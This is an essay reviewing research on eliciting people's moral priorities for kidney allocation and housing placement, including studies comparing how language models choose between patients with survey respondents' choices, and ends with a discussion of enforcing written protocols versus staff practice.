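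The main disadvantage of asking people is that their answers have no consequences for anyone. Respondents also see only a few facts about each patient and may make different assumptions about the rest. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, acknowledge that people may reason differently in an experiment and in real life. Their answers are therefore better evidence of what they think should happen than of what they would do if the decision were real.

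### From survey answers to a kidney exchange

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) incorporates survey answers into an allocation algorithm. Kidney exchanges help patients who have a willing living donor with an incompatible kidney. Two patients can swap donors if each could use the other's, and longer cycles work the same way. A computer searches for the combination of swaps that produces the most transplants, and several combinations often tie.

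Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to name four characteristics that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was named 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something not to. The counts were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use, 44 and 9 for general health, and 18 and 5 for dependants. The team kept the top three characteristics. The counts partly measure which characteristics came to mind, and the instructions had given age as an example.

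They then described eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people each chose between the patients in all 28 possible pairs, giving 8,092 answers. The team used these answers to score the patients with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the pairwise logit formula with a score *p* in place of *e* to the power *v*. The chance of choosing one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores.

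| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drank heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drank, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drank heavily, cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drank, cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drank heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, drank heavily, cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

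The first patient's score is more than four times the second's, so the model predicts that about 81% of people would choose the first. This doesn't mean people consider the first patient's life four times as important, because even a slight preference would produce a unanimous vote and an enormous ratio if everyone shared it.

For this reason, it would be dangerous to let the algorithm add up the scores freely. The other seven scores total only 0.483, so the algorithm would save one patient of the first kind in preference to one of each of the others. Respondents had never compared different numbers of patients, and Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, *Q*. It then solves the problem again:

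$$\text{maximize } \sum_c x_c \sum_{i \in c} p_i \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_c |c|\,x_c \ge Q$$

Here *x_c* is 1 if cycle *c* goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't, |*c*| is the number of patients in the cycle, and no pair can be in two cycles.

Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching, in which each proposed match had a 50% chance of going ahead. The algorithm matched about 61.7% of pairs overall, whether or not it used the scores to break ties. Without the scores, every kind of patient had roughly the same chance of being matched, but with them the algorithm matched the highest-scoring patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring. Almost all the change affected pairs with a patient of blood type O or a donor of type AB, which are the hardest to match.

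The sizes of the scores could matter even in a tie. Suppose two transplants could go either to the first and last patients in the table or to two patients like the second. With the survey scores, the first option has the higher total, 1.003 to 0.472. Freedman and colleagues also tried evenly spaced scores from 1 down to 0.993, and with those the second option has the higher total, 1.998 to 1.993. In the simulations, however, the two sets of scores gave very similar results, so such conflicts seem to have been uncommon or to have balanced out.

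Freedman and colleagues presented the study as a proof of concept and did not recommend using the scores in a real exchange. Their respondents may not represent the public and had no expert advice on what skin cancer in remission means for survival. The survey didn't state how long each patient would live with a new kidney, so the scores, like weights inferred from records, may reflect how much respondents expected each patient to benefit as well as concern for the young.

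### Do people repeat their answers?

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to make the same choices about who should get a kidney at different times, in two studies with 15 and 40 participants. Many participants changed some of their answers, and answers tended to be less stable for the choices people found harder.

Inconsistency in a person's answers limits how well any model can predict them. Suppose someone gives her usual answer nine times out of ten. Two of her answers to the same question will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and even a perfect model of her usual answers will be right only 90% of the time. A survey that asks each question once can't distinguish a firm opinion from one that might change tomorrow.

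Instability in hard cases is compatible with the simple models, because the logit formula predicts that people will waver most when two patients' scores are close, which is presumably when the choice feels hardest. Changes of mind about which facts matter would be stronger evidence against the models, because then no single set of weights would describe people's choices.

### Rules of thumb in twenty interviews

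Keswani and colleagues found some changes of this second kind. Between January and July 2024 they interviewed 20 members of the US public, who imagined advising a hospital committee. Participants discussed which facts about patients mattered, then explained their choices in three comparisons. Each patient was described by six characteristics: expected years gained, dependants, obesity, working hours after transplant, years waiting and serious past crimes. The first comparison was tailored to each participant. The other two came from Boerstler and colleagues' unstable cases and split the participants 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

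Four of the 20 changed their minds about whether a factor was relevant. One said working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some said more information might change their answers.

Ten participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed the facts before weighing them. For example, some asked only whether a patient had any dependants, because losing a parent would be terrible for one child or for two. A linear model can't represent this, because if it makes the first child worth three extra years of life, it must make the second worth three more. It would then rank a patient with two children and 11 years to gain above a patient with one child and 12 years to gain, while someone who cares only whether there are children would choose the patient with 12 years.

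Participants also combined the facts in different ways. One went by years gained and looked at dependants only if the patients were close on years. Others gave each patient points or ignored small differences. Two counted children only if the children, or the patient, were young, so the weight on one fact depended on another. A single linear formula with different weights for each person would miss these differences.

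People could also give the same fact the same importance for different reasons. Some saw a long wait as a sign of urgent need, some saw it as a measure of how long the patient had suffered on dialysis, and others thought whoever had waited longest should come first.

These explanations are useful evidence, but participants may have come up with some of them after choosing. When Keswani and colleagues asked participants which of five general strategies matched their own, many confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. Three comparisons per person are also too few to test whether people followed their stated rules consistently.

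### Preferences that depend on past allocations

A person's priorities can also change with the situation. *Local Justice and Machine Learning* (Chen, Williams and colleagues, 2023) mentions Memorial Medical Center, a New Orleans hospital that could not evacuate all its patients after a storm. Over several days, its staff moved from putting the most vulnerable first to trying to do the most good overall.

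Chen and colleagues studied such shifts with an imaginary epidemic and a scarce cure. On Mechanical Turk, 33 people each answered 20 questions. Each question offered two plans for distributing the cure in phases, with forecasts of how many people in six overlapping groups would be cured, die or remain at risk. The groups were the elderly, the medically vulnerable, caregivers, people who had followed public-health advice, military personnel and essential workers. The value of an allocation was

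$$R = \sum_i w_i \min(x_i, c_i)$$

where *x_i* is the share of group *i* already cured, *w_i* is the group's weight and *c_i* is the share at which the respondent thinks the group has had enough.

Suppose someone gives caregivers a weight of 3 and a limit of 40%, and the elderly a weight of 2 and a limit of 90%. At first, curing another tenth of the caregivers adds 0.3 and curing another tenth of the elderly adds 0.2, so caregivers come first. Once 40% of caregivers are cured, curing more of them adds nothing, and the elderly take priority. Her order of priority has changed but her formula has not, so she is consistent, unlike someone who gives two answers to the same question.

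On average, respondents gave caregivers the highest priority when few people had been cured. People who had followed health advice and the elderly became more important later, and military personnel fell to last place. Chen and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. They also report that each group's average value rose more slowly as more of its members were cured, but the formula produces this pattern for any group with a positive weight. The respondents' written reasons are better evidence. For example, one respondent explained a choice by noting that many elderly and medically vulnerable people had already been cured.

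The number of questions is another weakness. Chen and colleagues used active learning, in which a computer selects the questions likely to reveal the most. They settled on 20 questions after testing the method on simulated respondents who followed their formula. Real people may not follow it, and *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that the method's success depends on the modelling assumptions and on how much people's answers vary.

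### Models built from people's shortcuts

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, responded to the interviews with a model that has two stages. In the first, a person "edits" each fact, for example by ignoring it, applying a threshold or giving less weight to each additional unit. In the second, the person adds up the edited facts for each patient, and the difference between the totals, *D*, takes the place of the difference in scores in the logit formula:

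$$D = \sum_i \left[h_i(A_i) - h_i(B_i)\right]$$

The function *h_i* is the editing rule for fact *i*. For someone who cares only whether a patient has dependants, *h* is 0 for no dependants and the same positive value for any other number. If every *h* is a straight line, the model becomes an ordinary logistic model. Cousins and colleagues fitted the shape of each *h* to a person's answers, with the constraint that it never switched between rising and falling. They also let one fact affect how the person edits the others.

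They fitted a separate model to each participant in Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, using 70% of the person's answers, and tested it on the rest. They repeated this 20 times with different splits. They also simulated five decision-makers, who each made 1,000 choices using rules like those from the interviews. The table shows the average share of test answers that each model predicted correctly.

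| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Random forest (many trees combined) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Two-stage | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The two-stage model predicted real people's choices clearly more accurately than a decision tree did, but almost no better than a logistic model. Its lead was larger on simulated choices, which shows that it can find thresholds where they exist, but Cousins and colleagues had programmed the simulated decision-makers to use thresholds. Real people may also think in thresholds even if a logistic model predicts most of their choices, because the two methods usually pick the same patient.

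The stronger argument for the new model is that it might explain a decision better. For one participant, its accuracy was 0.78, against 0.76 for the logistic model and 0.70 for the tree. Its curves suggested that this person made little distinction between one dependant and several, and considered the years gained only when a patient had no dependants. A logistic model would have hidden both patterns. But the curves come from the choices alone, and another process could have produced the same choices. Cousins and colleagues accept that they still need to test the explanations with users.

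Vincent Conitzer, Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong helped write the kidney-exchange study, the stability study, the interview study and this response to it. Their willingness to criticize their own method is reassuring, but the four papers do not independently confirm one another.

The two-stage model also assumes that people are more consistent than they are. For example, it requires that the order in which a screen shows two patients makes no difference, but people sometimes violate such conditions. Cousins and colleagues therefore ask whether a model like theirs captures how people actually decide or an idealized version of it.

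### Correcting for ignorance, confusion and bias

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to count the judgments people would make if they were informed, clear-headed and impartial. They describe a surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts and presumably liked some of them more than others. They propose an AI system that would learn from judgments the surgeon had made earlier about hundreds of hypothetical cases, then predict what he would decide under those conditions. If the system disagreed with him, he would have a reason to think again or consult others, but the decision would remain his.

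Their argument has three main premises:

1. Moral judgments should not rest on ignorance, confusion or bias. Most people accept this, since they criticize their opponents for such errors.
2. The judgments of an informed, rational and impartial observer are evidence of what is right, although they don't make it right.
3. Researchers can estimate from surveys and experiments what people would judge without these errors.

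The third premise extends US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall's argument that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study that supported him. They would correct for ignorance about kidneys by giving some participants more information than others and measuring how the answers changed. They would detect confusion by describing patients with three, six or nine characteristics. If someone gave a characteristic great weight only when nine were listed, the extra detail might have confused them.

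To reduce bias, they would leave out characteristics that people think should not count. In their preliminary surveys, the vast majority rejected race, gender, religion and wealth, among others. Since a postcode can still indicate race or wealth, they would also compare the chances of otherwise similar black and white patients and correct any remaining gap.

One objection is that whoever makes the corrections must decide what counts as an error, and may bring in their own values. Suppose 60% of respondents would put a light drinker ahead of a heavy drinker for a kidney. After reading a leaflet explaining that alcohol dependence runs in families, only 45% would. After reading a different leaflet about patients who returned to drinking and lost their new kidney, 70% would. Both leaflets could be accurate, so the "informed" answer depends on which facts the researcher includes and emphasizes.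 Giving everyone both leaflets would help, but someone would still have to choose which other facts to include.

Confusion raises a similar problem. Someone who gives dependants more weight after learning six more facts about the patients may be overwhelmed, or may have a good reason, like the interviewees who counted children only if the patient was young. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that it can be hard to tell which is the case. They also admit that editing the list of characteristics requires assumptions and can introduce bias, and they suggest asking new participants to check the edited list.

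The best defence of correcting people's moral judgments is that the corrections use those people's own standards. Proponents would prefer the answer a person gives after learning more only if the new information is relevant and the person agrees that it is. Some of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees wanted this kind of help, because they suspected that their experience as parents made them favour patients with children. A correction that such a person accepts does not impose anyone else's values.

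This reply works less well when researchers correct a whole population's answers. Most respondents may reject a characteristic that a minority sincerely considers relevant, and removing it then imposes the majority's view. Dependants and criminal records are even harder cases because the public is divided over whether they should count at all. Asking each person to approve the corrected judgment would be a good safeguard, but that approval is also an elicited judgment, and the person might not give it again a week later. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not tested all of their suggested corrections, so it is unclear whether these can reliably predict what people would accept on reflection.

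## What do AI systems do when they make the same choices?

Two kinds of AI system can choose between patients or households, and their priorities come from different sources. A predictor trained on past decisions reproduces their pattern. If a hospital rarely accepted kidneys for patients over 70, the predictor will estimate a low chance of acceptance for such patients. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from a vast range of text and from further training by its developer. If someone describes two patients and asks it to choose, its answer may reflect priorities that nobody at the hospital holds.

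### Predicting surgeons' decisions

In 2022 Ashiku and colleagues presented a predictor of the first kind, which estimates the chance that a surgeon will accept a particular kidney for a particular patient. They trained it on kidney matches from 2014 to 2018, and it was right in 96% of test cases. That figure means little unless we know how many of the test cases were refusals. A kidney can match thousands of potential recipients, of whom at most two get a transplant. On a list of 1,000, a program that always predicted refusal would be right at least 99.8% of the time.

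A predictor can also preserve faults in the information that surgeons used. The standard donor score rated kidneys from Black donors worse, whether or not the donor carried the gene linked to transplant failure. If surgeons refused more of these kidneys because of the score, the predictor would learn to predict those refusals, and would continue to do so even if the score changed.

In *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (2024), Telukunta, Rao and colleagues asked lay people whether this predictor was fair. In December 2023, 75 participants from the survey platform Prolific looked at ten kidneys, each with ten possible recipients. They saw the prediction, the surgeon's decision and a few facts about each patient. They then rated the predictor's fairness from 1 to 7, overall and between groups defined by age, sex and race.

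Telukunta and colleagues estimated which of six statistical definitions of fairness best explained the ratings. The largest weight, between 0.38 and 0.48 out of 1, went to the definition that requires the predictor to be right equally often for both groups. Almost none went to "equal opportunity", which requires it to correctly predict acceptances equally often in both groups. The predictor did well by the first definition but sometimes badly by the second, and they concluded that the public found it reasonably fair.

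The two definitions can give very different results when acceptances are rare. Suppose surgeons accept a kidney for 10 of 100 younger patients and 10 of 100 older ones. A predictor correctly predicts all ten acceptances among the younger patients but only five among the older ones, and makes no other errors. Its accuracy is 100% for younger patients and 95% for older ones, a gap of only five percentage points, but it misses half of the older patients whose surgeons accepted a kidney.

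It is also uncertain whether the estimated weights reflect what participants cared about. In the fitted model, a participant who simply gave high marks would look much like one who cared about the definitions on which the predictor did well. Both definitions treat the surgeon's decision as correct, so a predictor that perfectly copied an unfair surgeon's decisions would satisfy both.

### Nine language models and two patients

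In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (first posted in 2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people's survey answers. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three Gemini models, two DeepSeek models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, all from 2024 or 2025.

In the first experiment, each model made 14 choices between patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependants, and repeated the set 60 times. When only age or drinking differed, the models generally agreed with most people. They matched people's choices less well on dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependants. GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models favoured patients with more when nothing else differed, but stopped matching people's choices when age and drinking differed too.

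The second experiment used the eight imaginary patients from Freedman and colleagues' kidney-exchange survey. Every model had the same top two and bottom two patients as the 289 respondents. Among the four in between, respondents tended to give age more weight than drinking, while many models did the reverse. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

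The models also matched people in easy cases from Boerstler and colleagues' stability study, but in several contested cases most models disagreed with most people about which patient to choose. The models gave more weight than people did to expected years gained and working hours after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. People often changed their own answers in contested cases, so a mismatch there is weaker evidence of a real difference in values.

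Across the 14 choices in the first experiment, people went against the majority 17.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because one person answering the same questions 60 times would probably also repeat their answers. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult the same model repeatedly. If doctors were as divided as the respondents, some patients would now get a kidney because their doctor held a minority view. If one model advised every hospital, those patients would almost never be chosen.

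When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, the models rarely used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most often, but much less often than people did. Other ways of not choosing, such as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", were also rare.

### Fine-tuning on people's answers

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four openly available models on 3,960 answers, 30 from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more answers from each person. The table shows the percentage of those answers each model predicted correctly.

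| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With coin flip, before | With coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54 | 69 | 41 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 74 | 46 | 59 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58 | 77 | 45 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56 | 72 | 41 | 56 |
| Decision tree | – | 78 | – | 64 |

Fine-tuning produced a large improvement, but a decision tree trained on the same answers did about as well as the best language model. Fine-tuning had in effect turned a general model into a predictor of past choices. None of the four models had chosen to flip a coin before this training. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

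Perfect accuracy was not possible, because the models were given the patients' details but not told who was answering. If 75% of people would choose patient A, the best prediction for that case is right 75% of the time. The test answers also came from the same 132 people as the training answers, so the results don't show how well the models would predict other people's answers.

### Patients who harmed their own health

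In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 mostly newer models on a different kind of case. They ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning before the answer, for a total of 19 configurations. The most recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from April 2026, so the results may not hold for later ones.

Patient A and patient B both need a kidney. They are alike except that B smoked, drank heavily or took drugs, which can cause kidney failure. B has stopped, and a doctor expects both to do equally well after a transplant. Each configuration chose whether to give the kidney to A, give it to B or decide at random, then rated several statements. In a related set of cases, the question was how far B was responsible for the behaviour and the disease. The human answers came from an earlier survey.

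| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Is B responsible for the behaviour? (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Is B responsible for the disease? (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| Is it unfair to decide by B's behaviour? (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Gave the kidney to A | 67.6% | 9.4% with reasoning, 24.7% without |
| Decided at random | about 29% | 82.6% |

The models blamed B about as much as people did, but seldom chose who got the kidney on that basis. Some models differed from the average. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A, and GPT-5.4 mini chose B about a fifth of the time. A hospital that switched models could therefore change its allocation policy without meaning to.

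The patients' knowledge of the risk also affected the models' choices more than people's. The models chose A in 24.2% of cases where both patients had known about the risk, but in only 7.5% where neither had known or could easily have found out, while people's answers hardly changed.

The preference for chance depends partly on the set-up. When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, random decisions fell from 83% to 64%. Changing "decide randomly" to "flip a coin" had a smaller effect, lowering the rate from 79.3% to 73.5% in a test of five models.

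So wording doesn't explain why the models in the earlier study avoided the coin. Hosseini and colleagues think the difference in cases explains it. The earlier patients differed in age, health or dependants, which many people accept as reasons to prefer someone, whereas these patients differed only in past behaviour. That is plausible, but the two studies used mostly different models. Running the newer models on the older cases would help show whether the cases or the models account for the difference.

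The researchers also examined written reasoning from five of the configurations. In 279 cases a model rated B highly responsible and still decided at random, and in 97% of these the text described B as responsible and then cited fairness. This makes it less likely that the models had failed to detect B's responsibility. But the researchers sorted the texts with a fairly crude keyword search, and a written explanation may not describe what produced the answer.

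### What does agreement with humans mean?

In both kidney studies, the "human" choices come from survey respondents. A model that gave A the kidney 67.6% of the time would match those respondents, but it would not necessarily decide as a transplant surgeon would, and it could break a written rule that excludes past behaviour. A model that decides at random disagrees with most respondents but follows a recognised principle, allocation by lottery. Before calling either model "misaligned", we need to say whether it should match public opinion, the written protocol or clinical practice.

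### Language models and homelessness records

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, on housing decisions in St. Louis. The models were given ten pairs of households that 458 lay participants had judged in an earlier study, and chose which household in each pair would get transitional housing and which a shelter place. When given only the households' details, the models favoured the household with the higher predicted risk of returning to homelessness in some pairs and the lower-risk one in others, much as the lay participants had. When given only the predicted risks, each model was far more consistent, and all except GPT-3.5 leaned towards the lower-risk household.

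The second test used assessments of 1,584 households from 2021 to 2024. Because the data were confidential, the researchers used only two small models that they could run on their own computers, Llama 3 8B and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. Each model compared about 40% of the possible pairs of households, and an algorithm combined the answers into a ranking. The researchers did this twice for each model. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

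| Households | Llama, run 1 with run 2 | DeepSeek, run 1 with run 2 | Llama with VI-SPDAT | DeepSeek with VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

Neither model produced a ranking that closely matched the official vulnerability score, or even its own previous ranking. The answers that most influenced the ranking changed between runs, and some were blanks where a household had not replied.

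The researchers also checked how well each ranking predicted who received intensive housing help. For single adults, the AUC was 0.69 for the official score, 0.62 for Llama and about 0.52 for DeepSeek. Only 68 single adults received this help, so chance could explain the official score's lead over Llama. For families and young people, none of the rankings did much better than guessing.

Even a close match with caseworkers would be hard to interpret. As Pokharel and colleagues noted in *Discretionary Trees*, federal guidelines often tell caseworkers to put vulnerable households first, which can conflict with what their agencies' funders reward. A model that copied the caseworkers' placements would also copy any compromise between the two. The models found to resemble the public were larger than those found not to resemble the official score, so the two findings don't show that the same models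 do both.

A follow-up again used small models, Llama 3 8B, a DeepSeek model of similar size and Qwen 2.5 7B, and tested only their consistency. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, counted circular triples, in which a model puts A above B, B above C and C above A. Their measure is

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{\text{circular triples}}{\text{largest possible number of circular triples}}$$

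A model with no contradictions scores 1. A model that chose at random between the options in every pair would make about a quarter of the triples circular and score close to 0 on a long list.

The researchers also measured how similar a model's rankings were in two separate runs. Llama had the fewest contradictions on all four datasets, three of homelessness records and one of emergency patients. Qwen had the most stable rankings on all four but the most contradictions on three. Collecting more comparisons makes a ranking more stable but doesn't remove the contradictions. Neither measure detects a consistent mistake, so a model that ranked households alphabetically by surname would score perfectly on both.

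### Would a model follow the written rule?

The prompt in *Street-Level AI* described the two kinds of housing but did not include the VI-SPDAT's scoring rules, so the low correlations show that two small models did not arrive at the official order on their own. They might have come closer if the prompt had included the rules.

A good test would use cases where the rule conflicts with what the model usually does. If a hospital's rule requires a lottery between Hosseini and colleagues' two patients, a model that already decides at random would comply perfectly even if the rule had no effect on its choices. The hospital should also try a rule that gives the kidney to the patient who never smoked, and see whether the model's choices change. An auditor could then score the model's compliance the same way as the staff's.

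An ordinary program can add up VI-SPDAT points exactly and give the same total every time. A language model would be more useful where a rule depends on reading free text, such as a household's own description of where it sleeps. In those cases, an auditor would also most need people to check the model's answers.

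## Which should govern when practice and protocol diverge?

An audit can show that decisions 5 and 9 in the hospital's log broke the rule "sickest first", but not whether the hospital should correct its staff or change its rule. The hospital could enforce the rule, defer to its staff, follow a model of their usual decisions, or treat both rule and practice as provisional until a fair public process has revised the rule.

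### Enforcing the written rule

The first argument for enforcing the protocol is that it has public authority. Congress set up the transplant network, federal regulations state its aims, and its board normally adopts policies after public comment. A coordinator who skips a name on the match run doesn't have that authority. Enforcement also gives patients with the same recorded facts the same priority, whoever is on duty. Finally, a written rule makes staff accountable, because a skipped patient can point to the policy that put her first.

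When a rule is wrong, strict compliance repeats the mistake for everyone the rule covers. A nurse or caseworker who can see the mistake would have to harm somebody to stay consistent.

Defenders of enforcement reply that this worker should report the problem to people who can change the rule for everyone. If staff could depart from any rule they thought wrong, those who were confident but mistaken would do so too, like the bail judges who did worse than the algorithm they overrode. The reply is convincing only if somebody acts on the reports. If a network takes years to fix a known fault, its staff have a much better excuse for departing from the rule.

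### Deferring to the people who apply it

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that laws must be general and so will sometimes give the wrong result in a particular case. A fair judge should then decide as the lawmaker would have if present. Staff can often do this because they know facts that the drafters did not foresee. The St. Louis caseworkers' departures partly fit this view, since the households they moved up to transitional housing had higher estimated benefits than similar households.

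Favouritism can look just like local knowledge. The person who loses a place often never learns of it, so nobody challenges the decision. Aristotle's test also works badly when people disagree about what the lawmaker wanted, as HRSA and the procurement organizations do about organs given out of sequence.

An institution can reduce this risk by making staff write down their reason before anyone knows the outcome and having outsiders review a sample of cases. If the same good reason keeps appearing, the institution can add it to the rule. This is sensible, but it gives up most of the original claim, because staff judgment then governs only within limits the protocol sets.

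### Following a model of past decisions

The psychologist Robyn Dawes collected evidence that a model of people's judgments can outperform the people. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he described a committee that chose graduate students at the University of Oregon. The committee's ratings of applicants correlated at 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the same students. A linear formula fitted to the committee's ratings correlated at 0.25. Psychologists call this bootstrapping. The formula does better because it applies the committee's usual weights every time, without the errors people make when tired or distracted.

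Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein extended the argument in *Noise* (2021). They use "noise" for unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same, and "bias" for the average error. The two add up as follows:

$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Suppose doctors predict how long older patients will live after a transplant. Their predictions are two years too low on average and vary around that average with a standard deviation of three years. The average squared error is 4 + 9, or 13. A model that always gave the doctors' average prediction would reduce it to 4.

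That is a large improvement, but the model would underestimate every older patient by two years. If the doctors' predictions follow a bell curve, about a quarter of older patients currently get a prediction that is accurate or too high, and none would with the model.

Moral judgments raise a deeper objection because no later measurement shows who ought to have received a kidney, whereas Dawes could compare the committee's ratings with how the students later performed. A model that reproduces the staff's average choice is therefore more consistent than they are but not necessarily more correct.

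Dawes's results also weaken the case for copying people's weights. A formula that gave every predictor equal weight had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings, much higher than that of the model of the committee. Most of the benefit evidently came from using a consistent formula rather than from the committee's priorities. A hospital can get that consistency from a written score whose weights people have chosen openly.

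Supporters of models can fairly reply that noise is unjust, since a patient's chances shouldn't depend on which surgeon is on call. A hospital could use a model to flag unusual decisions for colleagues to review, much as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would have one advise a groggy surgeon. In that role the model would advise rather than govern, and it could be useful without being right about morality.

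### Revising the rule in public

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin started from the fact that reasonable people disagree about how to ration care. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), they argued that a decision can still be legitimate if the process behind it is fair. Their standard, called accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions:

- **Publicity:** the institution publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
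- **Relevance:** fair-minded people can accept those reasons as relevant to meeting needs with limited resources.
- **Revision and appeal:** people can challenge a decision, and the institution changes it when new evidence or arguments justify that.
- **Enforcement:** somebody makes sure that the institution meets the other three conditions.

A process also needs a method for weighing rules against cases. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described one he called reflective equilibrium, in which people compare their general principles with their considered judgments about particular cases and adjust either until they fit. Records of departures from the rules are a useful source of such cases. If the hospital's staff still think on reflection that a patient 210 miles away should have lost the organ, the rule may need to mention travel, but it can stay as it is if they change their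 minds when they hear the patient's side.

Critics can point out that public processes are slow and tend to favour people with the time and organization to take part. Fair-minded people may still disagree afterwards. Above all, a hospital that has an organ to allocate tonight can't wait for a consultation.

The natural reply is to separate the long-term question of what the rule should be from the question of who gets this organ now. A public process can settle the long-term question, provided that the institution has already agreed who decides in the meantime. Daniels and Sabin's conditions therefore also need an interim rule.

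### The kidney-function equation

For years, both practice and protocol in kidney transplantation relied on a formula that was wrong. Doctors estimate kidney function from blood creatinine, age and sex, and the usual equations also included race. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) explain in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* that the race adjustment gave Black patients higher estimates, indicating healthier kidneys, than non-Black patients with the same creatinine, age and sex.

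The difference mattered because patients who are not yet on dialysis can earn priority on the waiting list only once their estimated kidney function falls below 20, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. One widely used equation, published in 2009, multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159. A patient whose unadjusted result was 18 got 20.9 and would not have qualified until the unadjusted figure fell below 17.3. If her kidneys lost two points of function a year, she would have started earning priority about 1.4 years later because of the adjustment.

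A hospital that used this equation for every patient would have passed a compliance audit. The OPTN prohibited the race adjustment in July 2022. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to identify the Black patients on their lists who could have qualified sooner and credit them with the lost time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that hospitals had to search old medical records to do this.

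Khazanchi and colleagues studied the results in 181,314 kidney candidates, 31.1% of them Black. According to HealthDay (2026), 21,119 candidates received corrections between January 2023 and June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years, but the total of 51,061 years gives a mean of 2.4, so some candidates must have gained much more than the median.

When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 each month. The rate fell equally fast among other candidates, so the decline is not good evidence that the effect of the corrections was wearing off.

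Moving one person up a waiting list normally moves others down. If the number of kidneys had stayed the same, the increase among Black candidates would have meant about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings among everyone else. Khazanchi and colleagues estimated a rise of 0.6 per 1,000 in that group, which was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, although a small loss spread over many people is hard to detect.

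The correction reached only people on a waiting list. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* notes that the equations had also delayed referrals to kidney specialists, and credited waiting time can't help someone who was never referred or who died first. Hospitals also applied the corrections unevenly. In the first year, 32% of Black candidates' listings were corrected, according to CU Anschutz.

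Deferring to practice would not have fixed this error, because doctors were using the equation too. A model trained on their past listing decisions would have learned to list Black patients later. The remedy was a revised rule, followed by another that made hospitals repair the damage. Enforcing the old rule more strictly would have spread the error, though the uneven corrections are a reason to enforce the new one more strictly.

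### The VI-SPDAT

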